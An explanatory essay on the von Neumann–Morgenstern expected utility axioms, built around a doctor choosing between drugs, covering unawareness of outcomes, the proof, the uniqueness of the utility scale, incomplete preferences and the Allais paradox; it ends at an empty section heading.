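# The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and their assumption of a known, fixed model of the world

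## What does a decision problem contain?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents (such as people, firms or machines) choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will follow from their choice. If an agent's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, one of which rules out preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then we can assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that many people consider this work the foundation of modern expected utility theory.

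The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes as given a list of every possible outcome and the probability of each one under each gamble. The proof includes no step in which the agent makes this list, finds a gap in it or corrects it. So a person can accept all four axioms and still doubt that people or machines ever have such a list.

### A doctor and two drugs

A doctor has to choose between drug A and drug B for a patient. She thinks the treatment can end in a cure, in no change or in harm. These are her *outcomes*, the results she may care about. (The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls them consequences, and lets them be anything at all that may happen to a person.) A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities summing to one. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's form, her choice is between two lotteries:

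| | Cure | No change | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Drug B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Drug B either cures or harms, so the doctor could have left "no change" out of its lottery and gave it probability zero only by convention. The HET Website, an online reference work on economic theory, explains that two lotteries over different outcomes become comparable once each gives probability zero to the outcomes that appear only in the other. This convention is harmless provided somebody knows which outcomes belong on the common list.

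On Savage's account, saying that she *prefers* one drug to another roughly means that she would pick it if she had to choose between only those two. He wanted to determine people's preferences from their choices, and he distrusted introspection as a test.

Now for the utilities. Let a cure count 1 and harm count 0. "No change" falls somewhere in between, and where it falls is up to the doctor; say she puts it at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general formula:

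EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

For drug A that comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. For drug B it comes to 0.8, so she prescribes B. If she had valued "no change" above two-thirds, she would have prescribed A. A doctor treating a mild rash and a doctor treating a fast-growing tumour could agree on every probability here and still choose differently, without either making a mistake.

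Savage's form puts the uncertainty in a different place. A *state* is one complete way the facts outside the agent's control could be, as far as they matter to the decision. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of someone wondering whether to live on a boat, where the states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not. For the doctor, the relevant facts are about how this patient's body would respond to each drug. An *act* is an option, and Savage represents it as a function that gives an outcome for every state, i.e. as a row in a table:

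| | State 1 (0.6) | State 2 (0.2) | State 3 (0.1) | State 4 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | cure | no change | no change | harm |
| Drug B | cure | cure | harm | harm |

Adding up the probabilities along each row gives the same two lotteries, and the expected utilities are still 0.75 and 0.8. An *event* is a set of states. "Drug B would harm this patient" is the event containing states 3 and 4, and its probability is 0.2.

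Unlike the lotteries, the table shows how the two drugs' effects are related. If a patient's responses to the two drugs were independent, the table would need six columns instead of four, but the two lotteries would be the same. This matters once the doctor can run a test before prescribing. With a perfect test, which reveals the state, she could cure 80% of such patients under the four-column table, because drug A cures only patients whom drug B would also cure. If the responses were independent, she could cure 92%. She therefore can't work out the test's value from the two lotteries alone.

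Each column has to settle the outcome of each act. If the doctor headed a column "the patient has a healthy liver", but only some patients with healthy livers recover on drug A, there would be no single outcome to write in the cell. Savage discusses a version of this problem in which a cook wonders whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl that already holds five good ones. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage says there are four states, because the egg is good or rotten, and a rotten egg does or does not spoil the rest. The doctor can likewise keep splitting columns until each one fixes a result. Savage thought it obvious that this works in general. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Problems*, is less sure, because the world itself may leave the result to chance, or the agent may be unable to list the conditions on which it depends.

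### From Bernoulli to Savage

Early writers on probability held that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected winnings in money. Daniel Bernoulli objected in 1738 with a case that Savage retells, in which a pauper comes by a ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be a fool to sell it for 9,000. He proposed that people average the worth of money to them, which grows more slowly than the money does. Gabriel Cramer had reached the main idea earlier, in a letter. Bernoulli's rule of thumb for this worth was the logarithm of wealth, which implies that a pauper with 100 ducats should sell the ticket for anything above about 1,318. But Bernoulli gave no argument for averaging these worths rather than combining them in some other way, and later economists mostly used utility without reference to probability. They then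 noticed that choices among sure things reveal only an order of preference, so any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. As Schwarz explains, this view, called ordinalism, threatened expected utility because without a numerical quantity there is nothing to average.

Frank Ramsey realised in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty reveal more about utilities than their order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The 1947 edition added the proof in an appendix. Their theory assumes that the probabilities in each gamble are given. Savage's 1954 book removed that assumption. His agent has only preferences among acts, and if those preferences satisfy his postulates, the theorem yields a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Results of this kind,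 called *representation theorems*, show that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity. Savage thus derived the probabilities instead of assuming them, but he still assumed the states and outcomes.

### What the doctor's model can leave out

The doctor's *world model* consists of her outcomes, her states, her probabilities and her account of which outcome each act leads to in each state. A world model is *fully specified* if it includes every possibility and distinction that matters to the choice. It is *stable* if learning changes only its probabilities and not its lists of outcomes and states.

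The doctor's model would not be fully specified if it left out a possible outcome. Suppose drug B destroys the hearing of one in eight of the patients it cures, and the doctor doesn't know this. If she had known, she would have given "cured but deaf" a utility of 0.4. Drug B would then have given a full cure with probability 0.7 and a cure with deafness with probability 0.1, for an expected utility of 0.74, and she would have chosen drug A, with its expected utility of 0.75.

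She put a zero under "no change" because she considered whether drug B might leave a patient as he was and ruled it out. She never considered the hearing loss, so it has no probability in her model, not even zero. Decision theorists call this *unawareness*.

The definition requires a model to include only what matters to the choice. If the hearing loss struck one patient in 100,000, leaving it out would shift drug B's expected utility by 0.000006, and B would still be the better choice. For Bradley, a feature is more relevant the more the options' expected values change when its probability or utility changes. He also warns against listing everything, since every extra judgement takes time and effort, and an agent who tries to consider all the features of the world will never decide. A fully specified model can therefore be quite small. But the doctor can only check this sensitivity for side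 effects she has thought of, so she cannot establish that an omission is harmless while she remains unaware of it.

Instability looks different. Suppose the doctor prescribes for a year and then reads the follow-up records. It turns out that what she had been calling "cure" covers two conditions, a lasting recovery and a remission that ends after some months. Of drug A's 0.6, the lasting recoveries account for 0.55 and the remissions for 0.05. Drug B's 0.8 divides into 0.4 and 0.4. She decides that a remission is worth 0.6, and keeps 1 for a lasting recovery:

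| | Lasting recovery (1) | Remission (0.6) | No change (0.5) | Harm (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Drug B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

Her ranking of the drugs has reversed, although none of her old probabilities was wrong. Drug A still produces what she used to call a cure 60% of the time, and drug B 80%. In ordinary learning, such as when a blood test makes state 3 more likely, probability shifts among the same columns. The follow-up records require her to change the columns themselves. State 1, in which both drugs "cure", splits into as many as four states, and state 2 into two.

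Merging states can be harmless. Savage points out that "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state if the world consists of that one egg, but covers 2,048 states if the world is the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Someone who wants to eat only the brown egg can safely ignore the others. The doctor's merger did harm because she cares whether her patients relapse.

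A model can also be stable without being fully specified. The doctor who never hears about the hearing loss keeps the same lists, and so does one who never opens the follow-up records. A list's stability is therefore poor evidence that it is complete.

### Describing, advising, building

How much such gaps matter depends on what the theory is for. An economist may use it to *describe* choices, for instance to predict what doctors will prescribe. For this purpose, it matters little that no doctor carries a table of states in her head. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* states the standard position that rational agents need only act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Savage himself thought the theory predicted behaviour crudely but was useful in limited domains.

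An economist's judgment of whether a choice fits the theory depends on the list of outcomes used to describe it. Savage imagines a pilot who risks his life in a stunt for no apparent gain. The stunt makes sense once the description includes his need to convince his colleagues of his courage, because it advertises that courage. Likewise, the doctor may give drug B to the very old and drug A to the young because she cares more about relapse in patients who have decades to live. An observer who considers only cure, no change and harm may think she is being inconsistent. But if the observer may add a new outcome whenever a choice fails to fit, no choice will ever count against the theory. Savage saw this danger, and did not think any sharp rule determines when adding an outcome becomes illegitimate.

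Savage cared more about *advising* a chooser. He wanted the postulates in order to "police my own decisions for consistency". In this role, the theory can still be right even if people break its axioms, just as arithmetic is still right when people add incorrectly. In Savage's example, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 feels like much the same price. He then realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, so adding it would be a mistake. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, denies that the two roles are so separate. He argues that Savage's case for the norm itself relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

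A gap in the list also does direct harm when the theory is used to give advice. The doctor who has never heard of the hearing loss can obey every axiom, and if she follows the theory she will prescribe the wrong drug. An agent who cannot fill in a table at all gets no advice. Bradley defends maximising expected utility where a table is available, but holds that the theory is "not false but inapplicable" where there is none, which he thinks is quite common.

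Finally, an engineer may use the theory to design a machine, such as a program that prescribes drugs. If the program is to calculate expected utilities, it must contain the outcomes, states and probabilities or have a way of generating them. "As if" doesn't help this engineer, because the program's calculations will leave out any side effect missing from its table. An engineer could settle for a program whose choices an outside observer can describe as maximising something, but then the list of outcomes is the observer's, and the pilot's problem returns. Either way, somebody has to decide what the program does when "cure" turns out to be two conditions. The doctor can ask herself how much she minds a relapse, but the program can do something comparable only if its design or training has given it a way to assign a utility to an outcome that was not on its list.

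## What do the four axioms require, and what follows from them?

The doctor chose 0.5 as the value of "no change" by feel, and that choice led her to prescribe drug B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from her preferences between gambles, which are a firmer basis than feel. If those preferences obey four axioms, they determine her utilities almost completely.

L ≽ M means the doctor finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M. She strictly prefers L (L ≻ M) if L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not, and she is indifferent (L ~ M) if both hold.

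We can combine two lotteries L and M into a *mixture* αL + (1 − α)M, which gives each outcome α times its probability under L plus (1 − α) times its probability under M. If the doctor tosses a fair coin to choose between the two drugs, her patient has a 0.7 chance of a cure (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.8), a 0.15 chance of no change and a 0.15 chance of harm.

This definition already assumes that the coin toss and a single drug with those odds are the same lottery, so a doctor who hates tossing coins over patients cannot express that in her ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew this, and wrote that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at this level of the theory.

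### The axioms, and a doctor who breaks each one

The statements below follow *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), apart from one endpoint discussed further down.

| Axiom | For all lotteries L, M and K | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | She can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ K, then L ≽ K | Her comparisons line up in a single order |
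| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ K, then pL + (1 − p)K ~ M for some p between 0 and 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them |
| Independence | For every α above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)K ≽ αM + (1 − α)K | Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, leaves her preference as it was |

The doctor violates completeness if she judges neither drug A nor drug B to be at least as good as the other. This is easily confused with indifference, but a small improvement to one drug can help tell them apart. Suppose drug A now cures 61% of patients instead of 60%, and harms 9% instead of 10%. If the doctor was indifferent between A and B, she would now choose the improved A, but if she couldn't compare them before, she may well still be unable to.

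Completeness also requires the doctor to compare lotteries that no drug on the market offers. The doctor must judge how a 37% chance of a cure with a 63% chance of harm compares with a 12% chance of a cure with an 88% chance of no change, and must do the same for infinitely many other pairs.

Transitivity is easy to break by accident. Suppose a third drug, C, has the same odds as the coin toss: 0.7 for a cure, 0.15 for no change, 0.15 for harm. The doctor considers a difference of five percentage points in the risk of harm too small to matter, so in such cases she chooses by the chance of a cure. She therefore prefers C to A, and B to C. But the risk of harm differs by ten points between A and B, which is too much for her to ignore, so she prefers A to B. Each choice sounds sensible, but together they form a circle. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives the usual reason for ruling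 out such circles: somebody could use them as a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leaves her worse off.

A doctor who won't accept any risk of harm for any chance of a cure violates continuity. She prefers a cure to no change, and no change to harm. Suppose a drug cures a patient with probability p and otherwise harms him. For any p below 1, even 0.999999, she would rather leave him as he is, and at p = 1 she strictly prefers the drug, so there is no p at which she is indifferent. She ranks treatments by their risk of harm and uses the chance of a cure only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but she can't put harm and cure on one scale of ordinary numbers.

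For independence, suppose that half of all patients never collect their prescriptions, and that those patients stay as they are. The doctor has a safety rule. She never prescribes anything with more than a 10% risk of harm, and among the treatments that pass, she picks the one with the best chance of a cure. If every patient took the drug, B would fail her test and she would prescribe A. Once she allows for the uncollected prescriptions, the odds are these:

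| | Cure | No change | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A, half collect | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Prescribe B, half collect | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Now both pass, and she prescribes B. This looks like a mistake. If the patient doesn't collect the prescription, it makes no difference which drug she wrote on it. If he does, she prefers A to B.

That argument works only because the patient ends up with one outcome. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's tastes would obey the same axiom for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. Ingredients in a cup affect each other's taste, but the outcomes of a lottery can't affect each other this way because only one of them happens. Even so, Li describes independence as often the most controversial of the axioms, and people violate it in experiments, most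 famously in the Allais choices.

The independence axiom in the table must exclude the endpoint α = 0, where both mixtures equal K. Since K ≽ K always holds, including α = 0 would make every lottery at least as good as every other. Read literally, the version in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* has this flaw.

Li's paper, which reports a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical arguments, contains a similar slip. Its continuity axiom takes a best, a middle and a worst lottery, and requires some mixture of the best and worst to be strictly better than the middle one. But it allows the middle lottery to be the same as the best. Suppose both are a certain cure and the worst is certain harm. The axiom then requires the doctor to strictly prefer some gamble between cure and harm to a certain cure, which independence rules out. Only an agent who is indifferent between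 all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, and for that agent the theorem is true but useless. The Lean check doesn't cover this problem, because it tests whether the theorem follows from the axioms and not whether the axioms fit anybody. Requiring the middle lottery to lie strictly between the other two fixes the axiom and doesn't affect the standard proof.

### The theorem in both directions

Take a finite list of outcomes, and write L(x) for the probability that lottery L gives to outcome x. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

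L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x)

The sums run over all the outcomes, so each side is an expected utility.

If the doctor ranks lotteries by expected utility, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. Ordering numbers by size is complete and transitive, so her preferences are too. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)K moves smoothly from K's value to L's, passing through every value in between, so continuity holds. Mixing K into both L and M multiplies their expected utilities by the same positive number α and adds the same amount to each. This leaves their order unchanged, so independence holds. Therefore, anyone who rejects one of the axioms as a requirement of rationality must also reject expected utility as a requirement.

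The other direction is the surprising one, because it starts from bare comparisons and ends with numbers. The proof builds the numbers as follows.

1. Find a best and a worst outcome. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, and since the list is finite, the order has a top and a bottom. For the doctor they are cure and harm. (If she were indifferent between all the outcomes, the same utility for each would do, and the proof would be over.) Every lottery lies somewhere between a certain cure and certain harm. To see this for drug A, replace its 0.3 chance of no change by a cure, and then its 0.1 chance of harm. By independence neither replacement makes the lottery worse, and the result is a certain cure. Replacing everything by harm works the same way in the other direction.

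2. Show that a larger chance of the best outcome is always better when the worst outcome is the only alternative. Compare an 0.81 chance of a cure with an 0.80 chance, with harm otherwise in both cases. The two gambles share an 0.80 chance of a cure and an 0.19 chance of harm. They differ only in the remaining hundredth, where one gives a cure and the other gives harm. The doctor prefers a cure to harm, so by independence she prefers the gamble with 0.81.

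3. Use continuity to measure each lottery. Since any lottery L lies between cure and harm, there is some gamble between those two, with a chance p of a cure, that the doctor finds exactly as good as L. By step 2 only one p can do this. Call it L's utility, U(L). A certain cure gets 1 and certain harm gets 0. For "no change", we have to ask her. Would she leave the patient as he is, or give him a drug that cures with probability p and otherwise harms? At p = 0.9 she gives the drug, and at 0.5 she leaves him alone. Suppose she is indifferent at exactly 0.7. Then "no change" has utility 0.7.

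4. Use independence to replace outcomes by their equivalents. Drug A gives "no change" with probability 0.3. She is indifferent between "no change" and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of a cure and an 0.3 chance of harm, so she can swap one for the other inside drug A without making it any better or worse. The chance of a cure becomes 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.81, and the chance of harm becomes 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19. Drug A is therefore exactly as good as an 0.81 chance of a cure with harm otherwise. Drug B already has that form, with 0.80.

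5. Compare the results. By step 2, 0.81 beats 0.80, and by transitivity she prefers drug A to drug B.

Step 4 works for any lotteries. If L is as good as a U(L) chance of a cure, and M is as good as a U(M) chance, then two swaps show that

U(αL + (1 − α)M) = αU(L) + (1 − α)U(M)

In other words, utility is linear in probability. Any lottery is a mixture of its own outcomes, so applying the equation repeatedly gives the expected utility formula, U(L) = Σ L(x)u(x), where u(x) is the utility of getting x for certain. Bernoulli had no argument for averaging utilities, but here it follows from independence.

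Step 1 relies on the list of outcomes being finite, since an infinite list may have no best outcome. Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general version of the theorem in 1953 that needs neither a best outcome nor a worst one.

### How much of the scale is arbitrary?

The doctor's values of 0 for harm and 1 for a cure were a convention. If we give harm −10 and a cure 10 instead, "no change" gets a utility of 4. Drug A now has an expected utility of 6.2 and drug B has 6, so she still chooses A. Under the theorem's uniqueness clause, another function v represents the same preferences as u if and only if v = au + c, for some positive number a and some number c.

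To see why, suppose v also represents her preferences. She is indifferent between "no change" and the 0.7 gamble, so v must give both the same expected value:

v(no change) = 0.7 × v(cure) + 0.3 × v(harm)

We can pick any values for harm and cure, provided cure gets the larger one, and this equation then determines the value of "no change". Each additional outcome has its own equation of this kind. Picking the two values is like picking the numbers for water's freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, and it doesn't affect the ratios between differences. "No change" is 0.7 above harm and 0.3 below cure on the original scale, and 14 above and 6 below on the new one, so the ratio is seven to three on both.

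A change to the utilities that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change which drug has the higher expected utility. Squaring the original utilities leaves cure at 1 and harm at 0, but moves "no change" to 0.49. Drug A's expected utility drops to 0.747 and drug B's stays at 0.80, so picking the higher number gives the wrong drug. The theorem therefore counters the ordinalists by showing that choices among lotteries reveal how the gaps between outcomes compare, as well as the order of the outcomes.

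With three outcomes, the doctor's one answer (0.7) settles her preferences over all of the infinitely many lotteries. With a hundred outcomes, she would need to give 98 answers, one for each outcome other than the best and the worst. If she later learns that drug B leaves some patients cured but deaf, her earlier answers don't determine the utility of that outcome.

### What utility does not mean here

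A utility of 0.7 does not mean that a patient whose condition stays the same is 70% as happy as one who recovers. Two doctors could both switch at 0.7 for different reasons. One thinks "no change" is halfway between harm and a cure for the patient's wellbeing, but she dislikes risk and wants better than even odds before she gambles. The other doesn't mind risk, but thinks "no change" is better than halfway. They rank every lottery over these outcomes the same way, so they have the same utilities, and you cannot tell from their preferences alone which doctor is which.

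The utilities are derived from the preferences and do not cause them. According to the HET Website, von Neumann and Morgenstern's hypothesis is formally identical to Bernoulli's but has a somewhat different interpretation. Bernoulli started from the worth of money to a person, whereas the theorem starts from preferences. "No change" has utility 0.7 because the doctor is indifferent at 0.7, so explaining her indifference by the utility would be circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

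She can still learn from the calculation, because she may find the question about "no change" easier than the choice between A and B. Her answer to that question then settles the choice. In a program that stores the number 0.7 and computes with it, the number does produce the choice, but only because an engineer built the program that way.

Finally, we can't compare utilities between people, or add them up. Suppose the patient is indifferent at 0.4, because he is more desperate for a cure. By his utilities drug A scores 0.72 and drug B scores 0.80. To settle the disagreement, we might add his utilities to the doctor's, which gives 1.53 for A and 1.60 for B. But multiplying all the doctor's utilities by ten represents her preferences just as well, and then the totals are 8.82 for A and 8.80 for B. Which drug has the higher total depends on a choice of units that has nothing to do with either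 person's preferences. Adding utilities therefore requires a further principle for matching the scales.

### What survives without completeness?

The doctor's choice between A and B now depends on the exact probability at which she is indifferent, and she may not have one. If it were 0.65 instead of 0.7, drug A would score 0.795 and she would prescribe B. It isn't obvious that anyone has preferences this precise, and von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted it themselves. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they call it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats completeness as valid is "appropriate or even convenient" (quoted in McCarthy et al.). Earlier in the book they sketch an alternative in which utility has several dimensions instead of one, but they don't develop it.

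Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) was the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness, and it kept a single numerical utility function. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He argued that some comparisons involve situations a person will never face, that others are too complex for intuition, and that a person may be willing to give only a rough answer. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, but won't say exactly where the break-even point lies. Aumann asked whether rationality requires an exact break-even point.

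Suppose the doctor would rather leave the patient as he is if the chance of a cure is below 0.6, would rather take the gamble if it is above 0.8, and has no view in between. Aumann's approach still gives her a utility function whose expected value is higher for L than for M whenever she strictly prefers L to M. But a higher expected value for L no longer implies that she prefers it. A function that assigns "no change" a utility of 0.7 gives drug A a higher expected utility than drug B, while one that assigns it 0.62 ranks B above A. Both are legitimate utility functions for her, so an observer who knew only one of them would wrongly infer that she prefers one drug to the other.

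In 1964 Aumann published a correction because one of his theorems was false as first stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The doctor's preferences meet the first condition because she only needs to check the values 0.6 and 0.8. If one lottery does better than another at both ends of that range, it does better everywhere in between. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* list a further corrigendum by Aumann for a minor error.

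Keeping all the legitimate utility functions avoids the misleading single number. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and counts L as at least as good as M only if every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility. For the doctor, the set contains every function that assigns 1 to a cure, 0 to harm and a value from 0.6 to 0.8 to "no change". The table adds the improved version of drug A (0.61, 0.3, 0.09) and a new drug, D, which cures with probability 0.7, changes nothing with probability 0.2 and harms with probability 0.1.

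| Utility of "no change" | Drug A | Improved A | Drug B | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Drug D is best in every row, so the doctor should prescribe it if it is available, and her vagueness about "no change" doesn't affect that choice. The improved A also beats the original in every row. But neither version of A beats B in every row, and B doesn't beat either version in every row. Improving A slightly didn't make it better than B, which is the pattern that distinguished an inability to compare from indifference.

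Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set of utility functions exists whenever the preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes meets the second condition. They also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. So most of the original theorem still holds. The agent still averages utilities by probability, but she uses several utility functions and acts on a comparison only where they agree.

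How far the result extends depends on how many outcomes there are. McCarthy and colleagues study it for any collection whose members can be mixed as lotteries can, and they measure the collection's size by its dimension. For lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, the dimension is one less than the number of outcomes, so it is two in the doctor's case. If the dimension is finite or countably infinite, independence and a suitable form of continuity guarantee a set of utility functions. If it is uncountable, there are always some preferences that satisfy both conditions but have no such set. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) drops transitivity and continuity as well as completeness. It still obtains a representation, though a more complicated one, from independence and the requirement that each lottery is at least as good as itself.

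The doctor knows the odds, so her incomplete preferences come from what she wants. McCarthy and colleagues observe that incomplete preferences can also come from incomplete beliefs, or from both. A doctor who couldn't say whether drug B cures 75% or 85% of patients might use a set of probabilities in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework doesn't allow this, because each lottery is defined with specific probabilities.

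A defender of completeness can reply that the doctor must prescribe something. If preferring a drug means picking it when there are only two options, which is roughly Savage's definition, then she always has a preference and completeness holds almost automatically. But her preferences may then violate transitivity. If she has nothing to guide her choice between A and B, or between B and the improved A, she might pick A over B on Monday and B over the improved A on Tuesday. She would always pick the improved A over the original, so her three preferences form a cycle.

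## What do the axioms take as given about the world?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries, so the lotteries must be specified before anyone can ask whether a doctor's ranking obeys the axioms. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) point out in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that the setting is sparser than Savage's because it has a set of outcomes but no states.

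The axioms apply to a set of outcomes that is fixed in advance. David MacIver, in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, objects that an agent would need to know the best and worst things that could happen, which is realistic only in small, well-understood problems. Herstein and Milnor's general version of the theorem avoids part of this objection because it doesn't require a best or worst outcome. But it still starts from a fixed set, and completeness still requires the agent to be able to compare any two outcomes in it.

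The probabilities have to be exact, so drug A must cure with probability 0.6, not "about 0.6". MacIver argues that even perfect information about lotteries might not be enough to choose between them. Suppose the digits of one probability are 0 until a computer program halts and 1 afterwards, and a second probability depends on another program in the same way. To say which is larger, the agent has to know which program halts first, and no general method can settle whether a program ever halts. This problem is less serious than it seems, since two programs that both run for a long time give nearly equal probabilities, and a wrong choice then makes almost no difference. MacIver recommends not caring about such choices. His more practical point is that real agents choose between near-equals somewhat randomly, perhaps picking one 60% of the time, whereas the axioms require a definite answer.

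The theory also ignores the stages in which chance operates, as the doctor's coin toss between the two drugs showed. A lottery with further lotteries among its prizes is called a *compound lottery*. Mongin and Baccelli note that the formalism treats every compound lottery as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same final odds.

Finally, the axioms apply to a person's ranking at one time and don't constrain how it changes as the person learns. MacIver would probably accept a durian the first time somebody offered him one and refuse the second. He wouldn't be contradicting himself, because he would have found out what durian tastes like. Similarly, a gambler who is learning which slot machine pays best will keep changing machines, even if the value he puts on money stays the same.

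### An outcome that is not on the list

With "no change" at 0.7, drug D from the previous section (0.7 cure, 0.2 no change, 0.1 harm) scored 0.84 against drug A's 0.81. Suppose the doctor now learns that one in seven of the patients D cures goes deaf, and write r for the utility of being cured but deaf. D's expected utility becomes

0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × r + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74 + 0.1r

She should switch to drug A if r is below 0.7, that is, if she would rather leave a patient as he is than cure him and deafen him.

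She can't work out from her earlier preferences whether it is. If she picks any number for r, keeps the other three utilities, and ranks all lotteries over the four outcomes by expected utility, her new ranking satisfies all four axioms, because every expected utility ranking does. It also agrees with her old ranking on every lottery that carries no risk of deafness. This holds for r = 0.9, for r = −50 (deafness is far worse than harm) and for r = 3 (deafness is better than full health), so the axioms put no constraint on r.

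Once the doctor has a view about deafness, she can measure it with gambles, as she did for "no change", but she has to get the view from somewhere else. The axioms don't even require her to keep her old preferences among lotteries that can't result in deafness.

### The Allais choices

The list's level of detail matters, as well as which outcomes it includes. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known illustration, in which someone faces two choices with prizes in French francs.

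| Choice | Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First | Riskier | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Second | Safer | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Second | Riskier | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utility function over these three prizes allows this. A preference for the safer option in the first choice means that

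u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

and adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0)

The last line is a preference for the safer option in the second choice. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 500 million has utility 1, Allais's first preference requires the utility of winning 100 million to be above 10/11, and his second requires it to be below 10/11.

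Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant this as an argument about "the rational man" and not about "the real man". Allais thought that a certain gain of 100 million is worth protecting against even a small risk, but that a prudent person can go for the larger prize when both options will probably pay nothing. He also thought that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it stands alone, as in the first choice, than when it adds to an existing 89% chance of nothing. Independence rules this out because it requires the 1% chance to count the same whatever the other possible outcomes are.

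Savage made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem, then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. His rebuttal used a draw from a hundred numbered tickets or balls. On balls 1 to 10 the riskier option pays 500 million, and on ball 11 it pays nothing, while the safer option pays 100 million on all eleven. On balls 12 to 100 both options pay 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. If we ignore balls 12 to 100, the two choices are identical.

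Experiments have since shown that the pattern depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse, with people taking the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second, when the riskier option splits its extra probability evenly between the top prize and nothing.

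The pre-publication draft by Blavatskyy and colleagues, which includes two more experiments, lists the results of each experiment. In Huck and Müller's laboratory sessions, 36% of participants violated expected utility when the prizes were hypothetical millions. When the top prize was about $28, only 4 of 79 participants violated it with hypothetical money and 6 of 74 with real money. But in one experiment by Baillon and colleagues, with real money and a nearly even split, 56% made the reversed choices and 3% made Allais's choices.

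The reversed choices also violate independence, since the algebra still works with every inequality reversed. So the fragility of Allais's pattern doesn't show that expected utility describes people well in general. It also does little to weaken his normative argument, because his first reason concerned a guaranteed gain large enough to be worth protecting, and $28 is too small.

### Is nothing always the same outcome?

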